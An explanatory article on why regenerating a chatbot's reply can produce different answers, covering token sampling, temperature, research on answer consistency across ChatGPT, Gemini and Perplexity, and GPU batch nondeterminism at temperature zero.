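# Why regenerating a chatbot's response can give a different answer: sampling, reward models and the spread of tuned models' outputs

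## How a chatbot writes a reply, and what asking again repeats

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let a user ask for another reply to the same message, usually by clicking a circular arrow with a label such as "Regenerate" or "Try again". The new reply may reword the old one, include different material or reach a different conclusion, even though the message is the same.

Regenerating a chatbot's reply can give a different answer mainly because software chooses the text at random, using probabilities from a language model (the program that predicts text). The replies also resemble one another, often more than the question requires, because the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot usually narrows the range of likely replies. A user can therefore get the same advice five times even though the process is random, and getting two different answers doesn't mean that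 something has broken.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. When a user sends a message, the chatbot's software joins it to the earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions from the company that runs the product, then splits the text into tokens. The model takes in this sequence and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a likelier next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

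The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. Generating replies token by token therefore defines a probability for every possible reply to a given conversation. Nobody could list them all, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power 1,000 different sequences of 200 tokens.

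Many current models write out reasoning before the reply the user sees. The same loop produces this reasoning, so a second attempt normally generates new reasoning too.

### What the button does

Regenerating a reply means drawing a second time from the same distribution. Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape guide *Response regeneration* (2025) tells designers of chat products that the button resends exactly the same input and the model goes through a new round of sampling. The guide compares this to reshuffling a deck of cards, but a loaded die would be a closer comparison because, unlike the orders of a fairly shuffled deck, some replies are far more likely than others. When Navarro (2024) asked on a Microsoft forum how to build the feature, in *How can i implement regenerate button in my custom chatgpt*, a moderator replied that the program should send the model the same prompt again.

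The model therefore does not normally see its earlier answer, so it cannot use that answer to avoid repeating itself or to improve. Typing "try again" into the chat is different, as Cloudscape points out, because it adds a new message. The model then reads the old answer as part of the conversation, and every probability can shift. Dartmouth's help page *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes an arrow icon that offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise"; the last two change the request. A deployed product may also run a fresh web search or pass the message to a different model, so the input or the distribution is no longer quite the same.

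### Temperature

The softmax formula usually includes one adjustable number, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, which leaves the scores unchanged when it is 1. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

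Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two separate draws agree when both land on the same token, so the chance of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 0.51. The results for other temperatures are below.

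| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Chance that two draws agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The tokens keep the same ranking in every row, and only the odds between them change. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software skips it and picks the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, the same input then always produces the same reply, but in practice replies can still vary.

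### How small differences add up

Even a model that strongly favours one token at every step will seldom write the same long reply twice. If the top token always has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has the other 0.01, two replies agree at any one step with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.9802. For replies of 200 tokens, the probability that they agree at every step is 0.9802²⁰⁰, or about 2%. About half of all such pairs differ by the 35th token.

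Real text is much less even than this. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues at Alibaba ran the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics at temperature 1 and recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at each step, and it is zero when one token is certain. It was below 0.01 at about half of the steps. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means the less likely one has a probability of roughly 0.1%. At a fifth of the steps, entropy was above 0.672, which is about the level of a 60/40 split between two tokens. If every fifth token were a 60/40 split and all the rest were certain, the first 50 tokens of two replies would still match about once in 700 attempts.

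The tokens the model was least certain about tended to come where the reasoning could change direction, such as "however", "since", "suppose" and "wait". The near-certain ones were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain, high-entropy tokens forks, and they tested the label by giving those tokens a separate temperature. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the model's scores far more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it at the other tokens could make the output nonsensical.

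A fork matters because the software never removes a token it has drawn, and the model computes every later probability from text that contains that token. A reasoning model can write "wait" and take another route, but it does so by adding tokens, and the earlier ones remain. In an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), a model asked for the British head of state might begin by stating the current year. If it draws "2021", it will go on to name Queen Elizabeth, and if it draws "2024", King Charles. Similarly, a story that continues from "Billy woke up in a hotel" will have little in common with one that continues from "Billy woke up in a spaceship".

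To find such tokens, Bigelow and colleagues took a reply from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each position they swapped in every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the reply 30 times, and recorded the final answers. One question required identifying an American actress by her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At that token the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and nearly all continuations from there ended with Mia Sara, which was wrong. In a word problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis at a certain point and $504 if it wrote "by" there.

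Sudden shifts of this kind occurred in 63% of replies on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on a general knowledge test and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. These figures cover only the tokens the model actually chose. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of finishing a reply without drawing any token that substantially changed the spread of final answers. It averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task, because a reply has many points where such a token could be drawn, even though each one was fairly unlikely. The sample was small (30 questions per task, one model), so the percentages may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism should, since it follows from writing one token at a time.

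Forks can be hard to spot by eye. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which starts new attempts from points along a single greedy solution, lists the most common branching tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They are mostly digits, variables, brackets and signs, unlike the connecting words on the Qwen list. On the 2024 problems, 83% of the branching points fell inside a key step of the solution or right after one. Part of the difference between the lists may come from how the tokens were selected, since high entropy shows that the next token is uncertain but doesn't measure how much the answer depends on it.

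Early tokens influence a reply more than later ones, because the rest has to follow from them and the model usually has more choices when it picks them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has per token. (For the three-token example above, at temperature 1, it would be about 2.3.) In models from the Llama family, it usually fell as the reply went on. Chatbot versions had fewer choices even at the start, with a branching factor of 1.2 in the most extreme case, against 12 for the version without chatbot training. When Yang and colleagues started an untuned model's reply with an opening that chatbots favour, such as "Sure", the model's branching factor also fell.

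### Why software draws at all

Always choosing the token the model ranks highest used to work very badly for long, open-ended text. In the standard account, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue 5,000 passages from the web using different methods of choosing tokens. They counted how many continuations ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, and used the perplexity of the human text as the target.

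| Method | Perplexity | Passages that end in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always the top token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, got stuck in a repetitive loop nearly three times out of four. Each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely, and greedy decoding cannot break the loop once it starts. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that people do not write the most predictable text. They suspect this is a feature of language itself, since speakers tend to leave out the obvious.

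Text sampled from the full vocabulary rarely looped, but it drifted into gibberish, including an invented word, "umidauda", in a passage about stranded whales. The vocabulary holds tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Each is very unlikely, but their combined probability is high enough that the model occasionally picks one and then has to continue from it.

Both common remedies cut off this tail before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, the three-token example loses its last token, and the other two probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. Because k is fixed, a small k excludes good words where dozens would do, and a large k includes bad ones where only one or two would do. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to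 at least p. With p = 0.9, the example keeps two tokens at temperature 1, where they add up to 0.91, and all three at temperature 2, where the top two reach only 0.81. For GPT-2, the size of this set ranged from one token to about a thousand.

Neither method cleanly separates good tokens from bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 recent models and found that suitable and unsuitable tokens are mixed together well down the ranking. Any cutoff therefore excludes some suitable tokens or admits some unsuitable ones. Raising the temperature shifts probability away from the few most likely tokens, but much of it goes to tokens that make no sense. The losses from a cutoff also multiply at each step, so one that keeps 95% of the acceptable continuations at each of 50 steps leaves only about 8% of the acceptable replies possible.

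Companies have recently been discouraging or blocking changes to these settings, so developers who want less randomness often can't reduce it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, the fault that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error.

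### Where the probabilities come from

Sampling settings adjust probabilities that the model learned in training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B. It names George W. Bush, then continues with loosely connected text about governors, executive orders and calendar facts, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, called post-training, answers in two short sentences. Post-training usually begins with imitation, in which the model learns to predict example answers to users' requests. In preference training, which comes next, people or AI systems compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from those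 comparisons to score answers, and the language model is trained to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many recent models are also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Lambert sees imitation as mainly teaching format and preference training as mainly shaping style. Because the reward applies to a whole answer rather than each token, preference training can favour one kind of answer over another even when both are fluent and correct.

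### Wording, content and conclusions

When a chatbot's answer changes, the two replies may differ only in wording, as when one calls a method "quick" and the other calls it "fast". They may differ in content without conflicting, as when one story about Billy begins in a hotel and another in a spaceship, or when two lists of sleep tips share half their items. Or they may contradict each other, as when one names Queen Elizabeth as the current head of state and the other names King Charles.

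Researchers who measure output diversity, meaning how much the answers to one prompt differ, distinguish lexical diversity (differences in wording) from semantic diversity (differences in meaning). Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning, while a thorough paraphrase may share almost no phrases with the original and still say the same thing. The 2% figure above is for exact matches, so it doesn't measure how often two replies would disagree. If two replies contradict each other on a matter of fact, at least one is wrong, but two different stories or two sound lists of tips show only that the prompt had more than one good answer.

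## The same question sent 50 times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured how much chatbots' answers change when the question stays the same. They sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Each site received each prompt 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. This produced 1,200 sets of 50 responses, 60,000 in total, from 11 to 14 July 2026. A set typically took three to seven minutes, so the facts had little time to change during it.

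Every prompt called for a list, such as robot vacuum cleaners for apartments with pets. The researchers took 150 prompts from two public collections and wrote the other 50 themselves. They left out questions that had a single answer or whose answer would soon go out of date. A language model then extracted the items from each response, in order, and merged different names for the same item. Two people checked 180 of the extracted lists and found no mistakes in the first items. Only the items count, so two responses that recommend the same products in different words score as identical.

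### Three ways to compare two lists

Suppose a chatbot suggests the board games Catan, Azul and Pandemic, in that order, and on a second attempt suggests Azul, Catan and Wingspan. The Jaccard index is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Here the lists share two games out of four, so the index is 0.5. Rank-one agreement is 1 if both lists start with the same item and 0 if they don't, so here it is 0.

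Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes order into account, and it gives the top of the list the most weight. It compares the first items, then the first two, then the first three, and records the fraction shared at each depth. In the example, these fractions are 0, 1 and 2/3. In the version that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used, the first depth has a weight of 0.3 and each later one has 70% of the weight before it. The weights for three depths are therefore 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147. The remaining 0.343 covers positions beyond the end of the lists, where the formula assumes that the last fraction continues:

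$$\text{RBO} = 0.3 \times 0 + 0.21 \times 1 + 0.147 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.343 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.54$$

If the second answer had been Catan, Azul and Wingspan, the Jaccard index would still be 0.5, but RBO would rise to 0.84 and rank-one agreement to 1.

### How much the answers changed

The researchers scored every pair of responses within a set and averaged the scores. The last column below gives the share of sets in which the first item changed at least once in the 50 runs.

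| Product | Items per list | RBO | Jaccard | Rank-one agreement | First item changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 9.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Gemini | 8.3 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Perplexity | 8.0 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 81% |
| All three | 8.6 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 74% |

Two answers to the same request usually gave different lists, and they named a different first item 32% of the time. All 50 runs gave the same first item in 315 of the 1,200 sets, but the same whole list in only 65. The full text was identical in about one pair of answers in 1,600 on Gemini, one in 2,200 on ChatGPT and one in 11,000 on Perplexity. In roughly 1% of runs, the chatbot refused or asked a question instead of giving a list.

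When two lists had different first items, the first item on one often appeared lower on the other. Each list included the other's first item in 41% of these cases, and neither did in another 23%. One set of 50 answers about board games named 105 different items.

How much the answers varied depended mostly on the question. Differences between prompts accounted for 69% of the variance in RBO across the sets, though grouping the results this way would produce about 17% by chance. Topic accounted for 3%, product for about 1% and country for almost nothing. It was hard to predict how stable a prompt's answers would be, since its topic, language, length, source and other features together explained only about a fifth of the differences between prompts. The clearest pattern was that objective questions scored about 0.2 higher on RBO than subjective ones, after adjustment for the other features.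 The researchers' own prompts produced more consistent answers than those from the public collections, so tests that use only specially written questions may understate how much answers vary for ordinary users.

The three products' answers varied about equally from run to run, but the products often favoured different answers. RBO averaged 0.69 for two runs on the same product and 0.51 for runs on two different products. When the prompt asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time. Perplexity never listed it and named the same three other sports in all 100 runs. Changing product lowered RBO from 0.54 to 0.31 in the most open-ended quarter of the comparisons, but only from 0.87 to 0.78 in the most settled quarter. Asking a different chatbot is therefore a much better way to find out what else might be recommended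 than asking the same one again. Switching country changed RBO by less than 0.04 on average on each product.

### Finding the usual first choice

Companies that track how often chatbots recommend their brands need to know how many times to repeat a question. Earlier work had suggested seven or eight runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested whether that was enough to identify the item a chatbot most often put first, which they call the leader.

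In about seven sets out of ten, the leader came first at least 40 percentage points more often than the runner-up, and eight runs almost always identified it. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leader only 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%. In such cases, reporting how often each item comes first makes more sense than naming a winner.

The same problem affects someone who regenerates an answer a few times. Suppose one item comes first in 48% of answers and another in 42%. Three answers in a row will have the same first item nearly one time in five, even though the two items come first at similar rates.

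### What else can change between two requests

The random choice of tokens is only one possible source of these differences. A deployed chatbot has other parts besides the language model, and several of them can change between requests.

Web search is an obvious source of variation. Searching was optional for ChatGPT, which did it in most runs. It used the same search query throughout a set in only 2 of 400 sets, compared with 298 of 400 for Perplexity. Different queries can return different pages, which give the model different text to work from.

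Yet the searches that the researchers could see explained little of the variation. On ChatGPT, answers within a set that shared a query had an RBO only 0.06 higher than answers with different queries. On Perplexity, the difference was 0.12. Two ChatGPT answers with the same query and the same cited domains (websites) had an average RBO of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the same query but different domains and 0.73 for ChatGPT overall.

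The increase from 0.73 to 0.82 probably overstates the effect of search. The 0.73 figure weights every set equally, whereas the 0.82 figure pools all the matching pairs, so it gives more weight to questions on which ChatGPT often repeated its query. Answers to those questions may vary less anyway. On the other hand, two answers that cite the same domains may still rely on different evidence, since they can cite different pages of one website and the visible sources don't show everything the system retrieved.

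Routing is another possible cause, because a company can send the same message to different models. In June 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's fast "Instant" setting could pass a complex request to its slower "Thinking" model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI was also testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company stopped the automatic switch from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, except for safety. The notes also describe a smaller fallback model that, in July, took over when users reached their limit on the main one, so someone who regenerated many times could get answers from a weaker model.

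In *Ask Again*, recorded model changes were too rare to explain much of the variation in answers. A single model label appeared on 19,996 of 20,000 ChatGPT records, and another on more than 99% of Gemini records. Perplexity's records had no model label, and some changes to the systems may not have shown up in the labels.

Companies also run experiments and release updates gradually, so two requests may reach different versions of a product. If the products had been changing steadily during the test, answers further apart in time should have been less alike. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time separating two answers and how similar they were. That makes steady drift an unlikely cause, but this check would not detect an experiment that assigned each request to a version at random.

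The chatbot may also add personal information to the question when a user is signed in. ChatGPT began updating its memories of users automatically in June 2026, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. Paying users can also save up to 5,000 characters of standing instructions, and since August ChatGPT has taken more account of the user's local time. The same question typed a week later can therefore reach the model with different hidden text. Memory and personal instructions did not affect *Ask Again*, because its requests were anonymous.

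ChatGPT's "Fast answers" feature, which since April 2026 has let it respond to some common factual questions with a prepared answer, should make answers more alike. The feature covers users who haven't signed in, but exact repeats were so rare in the July data that it probably had little effect on these prompts.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could see only each website's output, so they could not tell how much of the 32% came from sampling, search, routing, experiments or the commercial service that sent their requests. Separating these causes would require changing one part of the system at a time.

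### The same records, without a web search

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, came closer to such a test by including everything the models needed in the request. They gave eight recent models the same 100 records of customer-support feedback and asked each model three questions, ten times each, about the top five reasons for giving feedback, the top three problems and the most wanted features. Each answer had to list themes and count the records under each. The models used their providers' default sampling settings.

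The main measure was theme churn, the share of themes that don't match between two answers. If two lists of five have three themes in common, six of the ten entries have a match and churn is 0.4. Between runs on identical evidence, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average churn at 0.616, which means that fewer than four themes in ten matched on average. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.706, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest average at 0.877.

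The figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. Software compared the names of the themes and matched those that were close enough in meaning. In a second round with Fable 5 and 100 records, churn was 0.552 at the standard cutoff, 0.357 at a looser one and 0.812 at a stricter one. Some of the apparent churn may be the same theme under another name, but about a third of the themes had no match even at the loosest cutoff. When a theme appeared in both answers, its two counts differed by 8% to 25% on average, depending on the model.

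More evidence did not make the answers more consistent. Fable 5's churn was 0.623 with 1,000 records and 0.726 with 5,000, though the second figure is based on only nine valid answers.

Bagal and colleagues then tried fixing the categories in advance. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn was 0.765 when the model grouped the records afresh each time and 0.104 when it worked as an agent that looked up stored themes and stored decisions about which records belonged to them. The agent's counts for matching themes were identical in every pair of answers. Splitting the records among ten separate model calls, with an eleventh to combine the results, did not reduce churn, which was 0.841.

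Much of the instability in this task therefore came from inventing the categories again on every run. Complaints can be grouped sensibly in many ways, and choosing one broad theme early affects which others are left to name. Storing the categories removes that choice from each run, though Bagal and colleagues caution that rebuilding the stored set could bring the instability back. They also measured only consistency, so the steadier system may have repeated the same mistakes.

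So large differences can arise without web search. The result doesn't show how much search contributes to the variation in *Ask Again*, because grouping support records is a different task from recommending a board game.

### What the regenerate button does now

Neither study tested the regenerate button. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent every request as a new, anonymous conversation, but users normally regenerate an answer inside an existing chat, often while signed in. Earlier messages, memories and personal instructions can narrow or shift the range of likely answers, so the 32% figure may not apply to a second attempt in the same chat. Their anonymous setup also could not have used Gemini's button, which works only for signed-in users, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*.

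Gemini's regenerate button works only on the latest response, and arrows let the user move between versions. Users who want a shorter or simpler answer can ask for it in the chat.

Other products let the user switch models when regenerating a response. GitHub (2025) added this option to Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers. The retry button sends the same prompt and conversation to a model the user chooses and keeps the earlier responses for comparison. Perplexity's version is called "Rewrite". According to AI Design Patterns, a third-party guide to chatbot interfaces, the menu lists models and modes such as "Deep research" and "Learn step by step". For Claude, a Guideflow tutorial describes a "Retry" menu where the user picks "With no changes" to repeat the request.

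ChatGPT's retry menu has offered its Thinking and Pro models since March 2026. OpenAI later renamed the Thinking levels Medium, High and Extra High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when a user selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol now runs Instant and those three levels, while GPT-6 Astra runs Pro. A retry at a higher level gives the same model more time to reason, whereas a retry with Pro uses a different model. Either way, the new answer comes from a different distribution, so a changed conclusion can't be attributed to chance alone.

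Some users say comparing attempts in ChatGPT has become harder. In *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Pro subscriber complains that the control for switching between old and new attempts has disappeared. ZhurinovBeket reported the same problem in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, and a reply suggested typing "regenerate" as a new message. That keeps the old answer on the screen, but the model can also see it, so the second answer is not an independent attempt.

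## A thousand runs with the randomness switched off

At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws, so the same question should always get exactly the same reply.

Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a test of this in September 2025, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with its reasoning mode off. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long.

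The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 replies shared their first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. All other differences came later in the text.

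### Rounding and the order of addition

The variation starts with rounding, because computers store only a limited number of significant digits. A calculator that kept only three digits would add 1,230 and 23.4, get 1,253.4 and store 1,250.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. If the same calculator starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it ends with 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

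Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In the programming language Python, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. The sum in brackets needs 22 digits, but the usual format holds about 16, so the 0.1 disappears. If the brackets are moved to make 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20), the result is 0.1. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

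A language model computes its scores through many long sums, often in formats less precise than Python's. A rounding difference usually changes a score by too little to affect the choice of token. But greedy decoding picks the top token however narrow its lead. Suppose "Queens" has a score of 14.001 and "New" has 14.000. If adding the numbers in another order lowers the first score by 0.002, greedy decoding picks "New" instead, and the model computes every later token from a different text.

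A few near-ties are enough to produce many different replies. If the text could go either of two ways at seven independent points, there would be 128 possible versions.

### Why the usual explanation is incomplete

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, but it doesn't explain why that order changes. A common explanation is based on how graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large language models, do their work. A GPU has many cores working at once. According to this explanation, the chip adds the cores' results as they finish, and the order in which they finish is unpredictable.

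If 100 cores each add a number to one shared total as soon as they are ready, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first, and rounding can then change the total. However, the calculations that generate text almost never work this way. When Thinking Machines repeatedly multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU, all 1,000 repeats matched the first result exactly, even though the chip was rounding numbers and running many cores in parallel.

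Programmers have two main ways to stop the result from depending on which core finishes first. When there are plenty of sums, the software gives each core whole sums of its own, so no two cores add to the same total. When there are too few to keep every core busy, it splits each sum according to a fixed plan. It might divide 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add up each group on a separate core, and then add the five totals in a set order.

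A server that received the same requests and grouped them in the same way would therefore return exactly the same replies at temperature 0. But the server processes one user's question along with requests from other users.

### How other people's requests change a reply

A server groups requests from many users into batches to make good use of expensive chips. Batch size depends on how busy the service is at that moment.

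Batch size affects how the software divides up the work. A large batch contains enough sums to occupy every core, so each core can do whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores. It may also switch to chip instructions better suited to small batches. Either change can alter the order of additions, and therefore the rounding.

Thinking Machines showed this by multiplying a single row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row should have been identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million. The example uses unusually large numbers that mostly cancel out, which makes the error easy to see. Running the program again on the same equipment gave the same mismatch, so the mismatch was not random.

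The same question can therefore get a different reply when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Other users' messages don't leak into the reply, and with most software only the number of requests in the batch matters, not their content. The user cannot see or control that number, so the replies look random even though the server as a whole is fully predictable. Only eight of the 1,000 Feynman replies took the rarer route at the first split, which suggests that those two scores were rounded in the same direction at most of the batch sizes in the test.

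Ordinary processors and TPUs (Google's AI chips) are affected as well as GPUs, because services that run models on them also handle requests in batches of varying size.

### Adding in the same order every time

The remedy is to write software that adds the numbers for each request in the same order at any batch size. Thinking Machines calls this batch invariance. It must hold for all three kinds of operation in the model that add up long lists of numbers.

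The first, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the model, is fairly easy to fix because one core can always do the whole sum for each token, even if this leaves other cores idle when the batch is small. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines divided the work the same way at every batch size, even at sizes where that was inefficient. This was about 20% slower than the standard routine.

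Attention, the operation that lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one, was harder. Its sums grow with the length of the text. Computing each sum whole can be very slow, so standard software splits it, often into a number of pieces that depends on how many cores are free. The server may also process a long prompt in several parts, or reuse stored results for text it has already processed, and both can change how it groups the numbers. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a sum over 1,000 tokens, for example, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

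With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman replies came out identical.

Batch-invariant code runs more slowly. In a separate test, one GPU running the smaller model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000 replies of roughly 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, about 60% longer than the original. Thinking Machines attributed much of the slowdown to code it had not yet optimised, so the difference could shrink.

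Exact repeatability is also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates the model's practice answers and another updates the model. The two may round differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without correcting for this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either corrected for the mismatch or eliminated it by making both programs produce exactly the same numbers.

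Thinking Machines released its method as an add-on for vLLM, which helps people who run their own models. The large commercial services still don't promise identical replies. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes replies at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic" but still able to vary slightly. In its guide to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns developers that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

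### Why the effect is small in ordinary chat

Chatbots normally sample their tokens, which makes rounding differences much less important. In the example above, "Queens" led "New" by 0.001, and after the rounding change it would trail by about 0.001. If those were the only two options, the change would lower the probability of "Queens" at temperature 1 from 50.025% to 49.975%.

At temperature 0, that tiny change reverses the choice every time. With sampling, it would change the outcome of about one draw in 2,000, and two independent draws at the same point would differ half the time even without the change.

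So when someone regenerates a reply and the answer changes, rounding is very unlikely to be the main reason. It matters more to developers who test a program at temperature 0 and expect the same output on every run. Long outputs are the most likely to differ, because near-ties have more chances to occur in them.

Someone who runs a model on their own computer, one request at a time, avoids the changing load and should see much less of this variation. A different chip, a new software version or stored results from an earlier run can still change the rounding.

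### What a seed can do

A seed is meant to make replies repeatable while sampling stays on. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the number the formula starts from, so the same seed gives the same sequence. If the model also assigned exactly the same probabilities each time, a fixed seed would reproduce a reply word for word, even at temperature 1.

A seed doesn't control rounding, which can change the probabilities themselves. It also has no effect at temperature 0, as the newsletter zansara points out, because there are no random draws to repeat.

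OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, marks the seed setting as deprecated, so it still exists but developers should stop relying on it. When a seed is set, OpenAI tries to return the same result but doesn't guarantee it. Each response can include a "system fingerprint" that lets developers notice when the company's systems have changed.

Google Cloud also describes repeatable output from a fixed seed as a best effort, and it uses a random seed by default. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, still recommends a seed as the easiest way to get repeatable output, but it warns that model updates may stop an old seed from working.

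### Which settings developers can still change

People who use ordinary chatbot apps generally can't set a temperature or a seed. Those settings are found in APIs, which developers' programs use to send requests to a model. Even in APIs, the newest models offer less control over sampling than older ones did.

Anthropic removed this control in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, developers could set temperature or top-p, but not both. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, setting temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than its default returns an error. The same rule applies to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For Anthropic's newest models, its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings.

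A company that relays requests to a model can handle the same setting differently. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers, accepts a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 but silently ignores it.

Google has gone beyond its earlier advice to leave the temperature at 1.0. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom temperature, top-p or top-k. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* asks developers to remove the three settings from their requests, and Google Cloud gives the same instruction for Gemini 4 Argon and the other Gemini 4 models. The reason Google gives is that Gemini 3 models manage their own sampling.

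Older example code can therefore be misleading. One of Google Cloud's examples sets a temperature of 0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google deprecated in the Gemini API in October 2026 and replaced with 3.6 Flash. If a developer keeps that setting for the newer model, it has no effect and produces no error. This is worse than an error for anyone measuring a model's consistency, because a test labelled "temperature 0" would be using the model's normal sampling.

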